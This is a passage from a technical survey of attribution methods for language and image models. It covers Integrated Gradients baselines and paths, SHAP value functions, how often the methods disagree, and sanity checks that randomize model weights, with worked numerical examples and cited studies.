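| Baseline | What replaces each token | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | the origin of the embedding space is neutral |
| Padding | the filler token that brings short inputs up to a common length | the model treats filler as nothing |
| Mask | the token that hides words during training | the model has learned to read it as a missing word |
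| Average | the mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary | the centre of the vocabulary favours no word |

None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold. Training does not require the zero vector or the average embedding to mean "no word here". Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects to padding because its embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. He recommends the mask, which replaces random words during training and should ideally be about equally close to all of them. He concedes that a trained token seems an odd choice for an uninformative baseline. A model like BERT, which is trained to predict masked words from their context, may also do so when the mask is used as a baseline.

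Many models have no mask token. Enguehard uses padding instead for GPT-2, which generates text from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. According to the paper, left-to-right models have no comparable baseline, because they were never trained to treat a zero or padding embedding as missing information. This leaves IG without a well-founded baseline for most of today's large language models.

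### Shifting every input by a constant

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) shows another weakness of the zero baseline. Its test adds a constant vector $c$ to every input and changes the network's first layer to cancel it. The new network computes $f_2(z) = f(z - c)$, so it gives the same output for $x + c$ as the old one gave for $x$. One would expect the attributions to match too, but with a zero baseline they can differ.

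The gradient passes the test, because $f_2$ has the same slope at $x + c$ as $f$ has at $x$. Gradient times input fails, because its score changes from $g_i \cdot x_i$ to $g_i \cdot (x_i + c_i)$. IG passes only if the baseline moves with the data. In the example above, let $c = (-1, 0)$. The input becomes $(0, 1)$ and the function becomes $3(a + 1) + b$, which still outputs 4. IG from a zero baseline now gives the scores 0 and 1 instead of 3 and 1. The baseline $(1, 0)$ gave these same scores in the original coordinates, so the shift has the same effect as changing the baseline.

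In a transformer, the equivalent change is to add one vector to every row of the embedding matrix and subtract it before the first layer. The model's output for every text would stay the same, but a zero baseline would be at a different point relative to the word embeddings. Padding, mask and average embeddings would shift by the same vector, so IG scores that use them as baselines would not change. Implementation invariance does not rule out the problem, because $f$ and $f_2$ are the same function of the text but different functions of the embeddings.

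*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's score not depend on its zero point or unit. A temperature, for example, should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The axiom assumes that the baseline is converted along with the input. IG satisfies the axiom in that case, but would violate it if the baseline were reset to zero after each conversion.

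### Inputs that no text can produce

Even with a suitable baseline, the path is still a problem. IG adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to a word's embedding. Because the vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions, this line generally passes through points that belong to no token. The model was not trained on such inputs, so nothing constrained its behaviour there.

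A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that real tokens have embeddings of only 0 or 1, and compare two models:

$$f(a, b) = a + b \qquad\qquad h(a, b) = a + b + 6a(1 - a)b$$

The extra term is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so the models agree on every possible text. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, IG gives $f$ the scores 1 and 1. For $h$, the extra term adds $6\int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\alpha\, d\alpha = -1$ to the score of $a$ and $6\int_0^1 \alpha(1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = 1$ to the score of $b$, so the scores are 0 and 2. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. Shapley values with the same baseline are 1 and 1 for both models, because they use only inputs in which each token is either fully present or absent.

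*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) looked for this problem in LLaMA-3.2, using a zero baseline and 20 points along the path. The word "Columbia" was the prompt's main clue to a political label. Plain saliency identified it, while IG gave disproportionate scores to the first tokens. The paper also plotted the gradients at separate points along the path. About one hundredth of the way from the baseline, where every embedding is close to zero, they were concentrated on the earliest positions and fell off roughly exponentially after that. The paper attributes this to the attention sink, transformers' tendency to attend heavily to the first positions regardless of their content. These gradients were also large enough to dominate the sum. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. This is a single example from a paper that proposes rival methods, but it traces the distortion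 to a specific part of the path. In mixture-of-experts models, expert routing along the path adds a further disturbance.

### Discretized and Sequential IG

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. It works backwards from the word to the baseline. At each step, it searches the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for the next word, called the anchor. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that does not lie between the current word and the baseline, and takes the gradient at the adjusted point. The anchor becomes the current word for the next step. Since the steps are no longer equal, each gradient is multiplied by the length of its own step:

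$$\mathrm{DIG}_{ik}(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^j)}{\partial x_{ik}}\,\big(x^{j+1}_{ik} - x^j_{ik}\big)$$

where $x^j$ is the $j$-th point on the path. The adjustments mean that the points are near words, not on them. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on one set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 with IG to 0.227.

With a padding baseline, the method did better than IG and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The tests removed either the highest-scored fifth of the words or all the other words, and measured the change in the prediction. In a control experiment, the researchers chose each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary, and the method still kept about nine tenths of its advantage over IG on one dataset and about two thirds on another. Most of the gain therefore did not depend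 on following words close to the original. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between the distance to real words and the test results averaged only 0.32.

The new path also makes completeness harder to achieve. In ordinary IG, adding steps reduces the error, but here it also added anchors and lengthened the path, and the error grew. Inserting midpoints between existing points reduced the error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another non-linear path near real words and report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

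Enguehard objects to a different feature of the path. IG moves all the words at once, so halfway along, the model reads a sentence made entirely of half-words, whose meaning may be quite unlike the original. His Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the other words in place:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ik}(x) = (x_{ik} - \bar{x}_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}^{i} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^{i})\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

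Here $\bar{x}^{i}$ is the original sentence with only word $i$ masked. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{SIG}_{ik}(x) = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{i})$$

This equation implies that, before the final rescaling, a word's score is exactly the change in output when a mask replaces that word. Two runs of the model would give the same number without any gradients. The points along the path affect only how the score is split among the embedding's coordinates, and summing over the coordinates removes that effect. In the example of $f$ and $h$, Sequential IG with 0 as the mask gives scores of 1 and 1 for both models. However, the scores no longer sum to the change from a fully masked sentence. As with removing one word at a time, two words can both score zero if either would be enough for the prediction.

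Sequential IG did better than IG in most of Enguehard's tests. The tests probably favor it, because removing the top-scored words is close to what the method itself measures. Sequential IG is slow because each word needs its own path. Computing the scores for 2,000 long film reviews took about five days on BERT. On short sentences, Sequential IG with 10 steps per word did better than IG with 250 steps, using about the same amount of computation.

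### Measurements on language models

Enguehard also ran the methods with both padding and mask baselines, on three BERT-type models and three sentiment datasets. One of his measures was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after removal of the top fifth of the words. A larger fall means that the method found words that mattered more. Averaging his nine results for each method gives:

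| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Discretized IG | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Sequential IG | 0.393 | 0.413 |

Changing the baseline from padding to the mask doubled IG's average score. Discretized IG beat IG in all nine settings with the padding baseline but lost in all nine with the mask. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, and its scores barely changed, which suggests that the test itself stayed the same. Much of the apparent advantage of Discretized IG's path may therefore have come from the weakness of the padding baseline.

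Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) later came to the opposite conclusion about the mask in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They compared all four baselines on a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They used 300 steps and about 4,700 texts, including tweets, sentences from film reviews and accounts of verbal abuse. The choice of baseline had only a weak effect in tests that removed or kept the top-scored words. Mask was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equally good. They chose zero, partly because the model's output at that baseline was usually closest to zero, so the scores nearly add up to the model's output for the text.

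The two studies used different tasks and different numbers of steps, but neither difference obviously explains the disagreement. Enguehard found that the mask also did better on RoBERTa, so the type of model alone doesn't explain the disagreement either. The results at least show that a baseline can work well for one trained model and poorly for another. Two baselines can also get similar test results but produce different scores, because they can select different words that are equally important to the prediction.

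For larger, left-to-right models, the most direct measurement is Nguyen's, in which changing only the answer tokens' baseline changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* adds evidence that the tests used to evaluate scores also have a baseline problem, because removing a token requires putting something in its place. The paper tested Gemma-3 1B on passages whose last word the model had to predict, replacing the top-scored tokens and measuring the change in the correct word's log-probability. A more negative result means a larger fall. With zeros as the replacement, IG scored −0.69 and gradient times input −1.56. Using padding tokens instead almost eliminated the gap, with scores of −0.81 and −0.80. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, gradient times input kept a clear lead with both replacements, by 0.43 with zeros and 0.55 with padding.

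### How SHAP represents missing tokens

SHAP has no path, but its value function must still specify the model's input when a token is missing. In the sentence "The film was not good", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning and moves "good" one position earlier. A mask preserves the positions but introduces a token that the model may not handle well. Resampling replaces "not" with other words, such as "very" or "quite", and averages the outputs. Each rule gives a different $v(S)$ and can therefore give "not" a different Shapley value.

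Naudot and colleagues leave out parts of the prompt and use the empty string as the reference. The empty string is still a valid input, so they measure contributions relative to the model's behaviour on it instead of assuming its payoff is zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers a mask token, arguing that zero and average values add artificial signals that the model was not trained to handle. A mask token has this advantage only if the model has learned what the mask means, which left-to-right training does not ensure.

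Resampling raises a deeper question about which replacements are allowed. Two definitions compete:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ are the kept tokens, and $X_{\bar S}$ are random replacements for the others. The marginal version draws the replacements without regard to the kept tokens, while the conditional version draws only replacements that would occur alongside them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence depend on one another.

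Suppose a classifier outputs 3 if a text contains the word "Kong" and 0 otherwise. Half the texts in the data contain "Hong Kong" and the rest contain neither word, so the average output is 1.5. For a text with both words, the marginal version of SHAP gives "Kong" a score of 1.5 and "Hong" a score of 0. In the conditional version, each word implies the other, so whichever is added first raises the expected output from 1.5 to 3, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each word a score of 0.75, even though the output doesn't depend on "Hong".

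Sundararajan and Najmi regard credit for unused features as a serious defect, because an auditor checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does. They tested a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values computed from the training data also gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical scores. The noise made every value unique, so fixing any one feature left only the patient in question to average over. The first feature fixed therefore received all the credit, and averaging over all orders gave every feature the same score. The same difficulty would soon arise with text, since even a short combination of ordinary words may occur in only one document of a collection. In practice, the conditional version needs a second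 model to propose plausible replacements, so the scores also depend on that model.

The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies only once the value function $v$ is fixed. Since many value functions are possible, they conclude that the theorem is meaningless as a reason for choosing SHAP.

The marginal version can instead produce "Hong" followed by a random word, which lies outside the data, like IG's half-words. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that neither version is right in general, since the marginal version describes what the model uses, while the conditional version also reflects how features occur together in the world.

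They illustrate this with two experiments on tabular data. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and hypothetical applicants reset their highest-scored features to the average. The predicted risk fell far more when the features were chosen by marginal scores than by conditional scores. This result is nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change that resetting the feature to its average produces. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

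Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version when the aim is to explain the model itself, as it usually is for a transformer. With text, marginal scores are computed partly from garbled sentences. Conditional scoring avoids this but may assign importance to words that the model ignores. When the question concerns whole phrases, grouping words may be a compromise. Treating "Hong Kong" as one unit removes the conflict in the example, but it gives only one score for both words.

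### The baseline as part of the question

The best argument for baselines is that we usually want to explain why one thing happened instead of another, and the baseline is the alternative, so it doesn't have to be neutral. Koenen and Wright (2024) make this case with simulated data in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. In their simulation, one feature had an average value of 2, and each one-unit increase in it raised the outcome by one unit. With a zero baseline, its IG scores measured its full contribution to the outcome and averaged about 2. With a baseline of average values, the scores centred near zero and measured how far each case departed from the typical one. Both sets of scores are correct, but a feature can be important in one and irrelevant in the other.

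For a language model, the baseline can be another prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the baseline is "The capital of Italy is". If each country name is a single token, the prompts differ only in that token, so "France" receives the whole change in the logit of "Paris". "Capital" scores zero because both prompts contain it, so its score doesn't show whether the model uses the word. Changing "capital" to "president" in the baseline and keeping "France" would test that. Sarpong and Commey also mention using a paraphrase as the baseline, which would make the scores reflect differences in wording instead of meaning.

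A contrast between two prompts is easy to state and can be checked by running the model on both. The prompts must line up token by token, however, and if several tokens differ, IG still has to pass through points between the prompts. A zero or padding baseline also gives a contrast, but with an input no user would type, so the scores are hard to interpret.

Averaging over many baselines still requires choosing which ones to include. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version of the Shapley value that draws baselines at random from a distribution, and the scores depend on that distribution. In the example $f = 3a + b$, an equal mix of the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ gives token $a$ a score of 1.5, the average of its scores under the two baselines, 3 and 0.

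## Why do the methods disagree with one another?

Changing the baseline can alter a single method's scores, and different methods often give conflicting scores for the same output of the same model. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, a term from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). For that paper, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements.

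Almost all of them (24) thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, because each method has its own scale. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on these answers.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a model rates the sentence "The plot is not dull" as positive, and two methods score its five tokens as follows:

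| | The | plot | is | not | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Method B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Ignoring signs, method A ranks the tokens "not", "dull", "plot", "is", "The". Method B ranks them "dull", "not", "is", "The", "plot". Three measures compare only the top $k$ tokens, here with $k = 2$:

- Feature agreement is the share of top tokens that the methods have in common. Both have "not" and "dull", so it is 1.
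- Sign agreement also requires the same sign. Only "not" qualifies, so it is 0.5.
- Rank agreement requires the same position in both rankings. The two tokens have swapped places, so it is 0.

Other measures use the whole ranking. Five tokens form ten pairs, and the methods put seven of these in the same order, so the pairwise rank agreement is 0.7. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, subtracts the $D$ pairs in opposite order from the $C$ pairs in the same order and divides by the number of pairs:

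$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{7 - 3}{10} = 0.4$$

Spearman's correlation uses $d_i$, the difference between token $i$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 8}{5 \cdot 24} = 0.6$$

The same scores therefore give values from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Ranking the tokens by signed score, from most positive to most negative, changes both correlations to −0.4, mainly because "dull" moves to the bottom of method A's list but stays at the top of method B's.

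The measures also give different values for unrelated rankings. Both correlations average zero, and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5. Feature agreement averages $k/n$, so two random rankings of five tokens share, on average, 80 per cent of their top four.

### Early measurements

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to two tables of personal data, a set of news sentences and a set of photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. One of the tables, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants using seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least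 three features, and random ones share 3.6 on average.

In the text experiment, the model sorted news sentences into four topics, and the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same position in both rankings. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top words, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

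The study's main results vary too much for one number to represent them, and they do not include the overall median rank correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey attribute to it. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches and their rank correlation reached 0.90, while IG and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and theirs reached only 0.001. The text model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time, so the study did not show how the methods behave on transformers.

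### Measurements on transformers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had already compared a transformer with a recurrent network. They trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, on five text classification datasets and explained 500 predictions from each. The methods were LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP: Grad-SHAP, which builds on IG, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. Averaging their values of Kendall's tau over the five datasets gives, for six of the pairs:

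| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LIME and IG | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The methods in each of the first two pairs work in much the same way, so Neely and colleagues left those pairs out of their overall averages. The remaining pairs had an average tau of 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods put a pair of tokens in the same order about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Even the two approximations of SHAP gave almost unrelated rankings on DistilBERT.

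However, correlations over a whole ranking can exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, of which two matter, and both methods rank these two first in the same order. If the other 18 have scores close to zero and their order is random, tau will average only 0.19. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows a film review sentence in which every method except IG highlights the word "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. In its other example, the model judges whether one sentence implies another. The average tau is 0.05, and the methods highlight different words. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the methods highlight the same words.

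In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) tested transformers that generate text. They summarised 500 articles from one news collection with BART and 500 from another with PEGASUS, then summed token scores to compare whole sentences of the article. With BART, Spearman's correlation between methods ranged from 0.10 (attention weights and LIME) to 0.64 (attention weights and DeepLIFT). With PEGASUS, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. Aswani and Shetty attribute the lower agreement with PEGASUS to longer articles and summaries, but the model also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

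They also tried to reduce disagreement by dividing each article into segments on similar topics and explaining each segment separately. Feature agreement rose, in one case from 0.33 to 0.67 for the top four sentences. However, four sentences make up more of a short segment than of a long article, so more overlap is expected by chance. Rank correlations, which don't have this problem, did not improve, and the highest one for BART fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

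The evidence for the left-to-right models behind today's chatbots consists mainly of examples. *DMDIntel* (2026) applies SHAP and IG to one negative sentence and one sentence of hate speech, using Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For the hate speech, SHAP ranked two slurs highest on both models, while IG ranked other tokens highest and was the furthest from the paper's reference ranking. The paper proposes a competing method, and two sentences are too few to estimate how often SHAP and IG conflict. But they show that attribution methods can still disagree on newer models, as does the earlier example in which saliency and IG picked out different words for LLaMA-3.2.

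### Different methods measure different quantities

One explanation is that the methods answer different questions, so they have no reason to agree. Koenen and Wright divide them into four groups:

| Methods | What a score measures |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | how sensitive the output is to the feature |
| Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation | the feature's contribution relative to a reference built into the method, often zero |
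| IG, DeepLIFT | the feature's contribution relative to a baseline that the user chooses |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | the feature's contribution relative to an average over many baselines |

Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this division well. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with IG, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second.

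Koenen and Wright tested the idea on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. They trained networks on 12 features and checked whether each feature's scores rose and fell with its true effect across 1,000 cases. When they standardised the numerical inputs to an average of zero, most methods did well and gave similar results, but the plain gradient methods did badly. In another simulation, though, the plain gradient methods almost perfectly separated relevant features from irrelevant ones when the effects were linear. A method can therefore be good at finding the features a model uses even if it measures their contributions poorly.

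They conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines, and that the disagreement appears when scores are turned into rankings. For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2$, with averages of 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For the input $(2.1, 0.5)$, IG gives scores of 2.1 and 0.5 from a zero baseline, but 0.1 and 0.5 from a baseline of the averages. Each feature's two scores differ by the same constant on every input, so they correlate perfectly across inputs, even though the two baselines rank the features in opposite orders on this input.

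The simulations made agreement likely, because the outcome was always a sum of separate effects. If a model is additive, so that $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, then IG and the Shapley value with the same baseline are identical:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

Transformers are not additive in general, and different baselines alone can't easily explain the results on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for both IG and DeepLIFT, and the two methods still had a tau of only 0.11. The architecture may be part of the reason. Sarpong and Commey note that the known mathematical link between IG and DeepLIFT assumes a network without skip connections, the additions that form a transformer's residual stream.

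### Comparing like with like

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same number, such as the same logit, and score the same units, such as tokens or words.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave it unexplained.

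The first step matters for language models because explaining a token's logit can produce a different ranking from explaining its log-probability. In the DistilBERT study, LIME and IG can't be compared directly because they differed at the second step, where LIME replaced tokens with masks and IG started from padding.

The third step may explain the modest correlation between IG and Grad-SHAP. Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input. If it used only the padding baseline, as the set-up suggests, it would converge to IG with enough samples. The tau of 0.48 on DistilBERT would then be largely due to too few samples, which a run with more samples could test.

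Sarpong and Commey go too far when they also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution (the rule for altering inputs). IG and Shapley values with the same baseline must match for an additive model, so a difference larger than the approximation error proves that the model is not additive. For example, IG and the Shapley value divided the credit differently for the earlier function that returns the smaller of two numbers, because the two numbers interact. In a transformer, such a gap still shows that the model contains an interaction, but it doesn't prove that the interaction affects any actual text, since it might occur only at points between real embeddings.

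### Some scores are unstable

KernelSHAP uses random sampling, so it gives different scores when someone runs it twice. Differences between the questions the methods answer cannot explain this variation within a single method. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, saw KernelSHAP's scores for DistilBERT vary noticeably between runs, while IG was relatively stable. The study gives no figures for the variation. Part of the result follows from the methods' design, because IG involves no random sampling and should give the same scores when repeated on the same input with the same settings.

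A stricter test is whether scores stay similar after a small change to the input or the model. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

Here $\Delta(x)$, the drift, is the average distance between the original scores and the scores after the change. No drift gives an index of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The changes include adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature, moving to the next moment in a time series, and using a different checkpoint (a version of the model saved at another point in training).

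The researchers tested the index on brain recordings, movement sensor data and electricity demand. When they added noise, IG's drift was almost exactly 1 on all three datasets, and SHAP's drift ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. On small photographs, by contrast, IG had an index of 0.99. None of these tests involved a language model.

There are also other reasons to be cautious about the figures. With an ordinary distance, multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies the drift by ten, so a method can look less stable only because its scores are on a larger scale. The results include a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, but a distance can't be negative. Random scores also drifted less over time than IG or SHAP scores on all three datasets.

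Even a sound measure of stability would not measure correctness. Sengupta and colleagues show this with a method that returns the same scores for every input. This method has a perfect stability index of 1, but its scores were useless for choosing features to predict electricity demand. Gradient times input had an index of only 0.21 over time, but its top features explained 87 per cent of the variation in demand.

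Attribution scores may also change between checkpoints because the correct attribution has changed. Suppose two tokens $a$ and $b$ always have the same value in the training data. Models that compute $2a$, $2b$ or $a + b$ then make identical predictions on that data, but the correct attribution differs for each. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that neighbouring words create a similar situation, since "very" and "good" jointly convey how positive a phrase is. The paper tested ten copies of a language model with slightly altered weights, ranking the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they received. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 between copies. This figure is for attention scores and doesn't carry over to IG or SHAP, but the argument does apply to them. An index that penalises every change between checkpoints can therefore count an accurate result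 as a failure.

### Does agreement show that an attribution is right?

Some researchers have used agreement between methods as a test of quality. According to Neely and colleagues, the practice began in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain predictions, citing their poor correlation with gradient-based scores. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention as an explanation. But on DistilBERT, scores derived from attention agreed more with the attribution methods (average tau of 0.17) than those methods agreed with one another (0.11), so if low agreement rules out attention, it rules out the attribution methods too.

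Neely and colleagues also question whether a single ideal ranking exists. If the model detects a contradiction between two words, neither word is obviously more important, so two rankings could differ and both be faithful.

High agreement can be just as misleading, because related methods share assumptions. For example, IG and SHAP have to match on a linear model, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats a perfect correlation there only as a check on the calculations. It tests faithfulness separately by intervening on the language model.

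Methods that share a baseline can also all give the same misleading result. In the earlier example $f = 3a + b$, SHAP with the baseline $(1, 0)$ gives $a$ a score of zero, just as IG does. Someone who took their agreement as confirmation would wrongly conclude that the model ignores $a$.

Agreement between methods is more useful when they are likely to fail for different reasons. IG can fail because it passes through inputs that no text can produce, while methods that remove words can fail because they create broken sentences. If both point to the same token, neither problem alone easily explains the result. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than a direct test of the model, since a shared baseline or an unsuitable choice of output could mislead both.

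Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of their responses about how they resolved disagreements, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, although the study gave them no evidence that its scores were more accurate.

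## Do the scores depend on what the model has learned?

We can test whether a method describes the model by changing the model and seeing whether the scores change. This test is more basic than comparing methods with one another, which leaves that question open. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if a method gives almost the same scores after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, those scores can't describe what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, called sanity checks, and applied them to image classifiers.

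### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test randomizes the network's weights layer by layer, from the top down. The researchers computed a map for an image with the trained model, then gave the top layer, which produces the logits, random weights and computed the map again. Next they randomized the layer below as well, and they continued until no trained weights were left. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new map with the original by eye, by structural similarity, which measures how closely two pictures match patch by patch, and by rank correlation, calculated once from the signed scores and once from their absolute values. They got similar results when they randomized single layers and left the others unchanged.

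For the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network of the same architecture until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same after training on random diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

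The tests included two methods designed for images. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to some visual pattern. It weights each channel by its average gradient and sums the weighted channels into a coarse map.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
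|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Guided Backpropagation | map stays the same | map changes, but still highlights the object |
| IG and gradient times input | outline of the object remains, signed rank correlation falls to about zero | signs change, outline remains |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass the randomization test and that Guided Backpropagation fails it. The result for IG was mixed. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after several stages of randomization, although the signed rank correlation had dropped to about zero almost at once. A viewer could easily mistake a map from a randomized network for a real explanation. The researchers made the same point with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output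 looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

IG multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, the score of pixel $k$ is

$$s_k = x_k\,\bar g_k$$

where $x_k$ is the pixel's brightness and $\bar g_k$ its average gradient along the path. Randomizing the weights changes $\bar g_k$ but leaves $x_k$ as it was. A black pixel scores zero in any network, and a bright pixel tends to get a large score of one sign or the other.

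Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1. Suppose their average gradients are 3, −2, 1 and −2 in the trained network and −1, 3, 2 and 1 in the random one:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the trained network | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Score in the random network | 0 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |

The signed scores have a correlation of only 0.2, but the absolute scores have a rank correlation of 0.8 because the two dark pixels come last for both networks. A picture that shows the size of each score therefore looks much the same for both. The effect is strongest on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the background is exactly zero.

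Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed IG with and without the multiplier. On Inception, removing the multiplier cut the structural similarity between the original and randomized maps by almost half.

A signed correlation near zero is also weaker evidence than it appears that the scores depend on what the model has learned. If the last layer's random weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero, any set of weights is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs of the weights also reverses the sign of every gradient and IG score for the logit, so a correlation of 0.9 becomes −0.9. The correlations therefore average out to zero over many randomizations, even if the pattern of large and small scores hardly changes. The spread of the correlations or a comparison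 of absolute scores can show whether that pattern has changed.

### Objections to the tests

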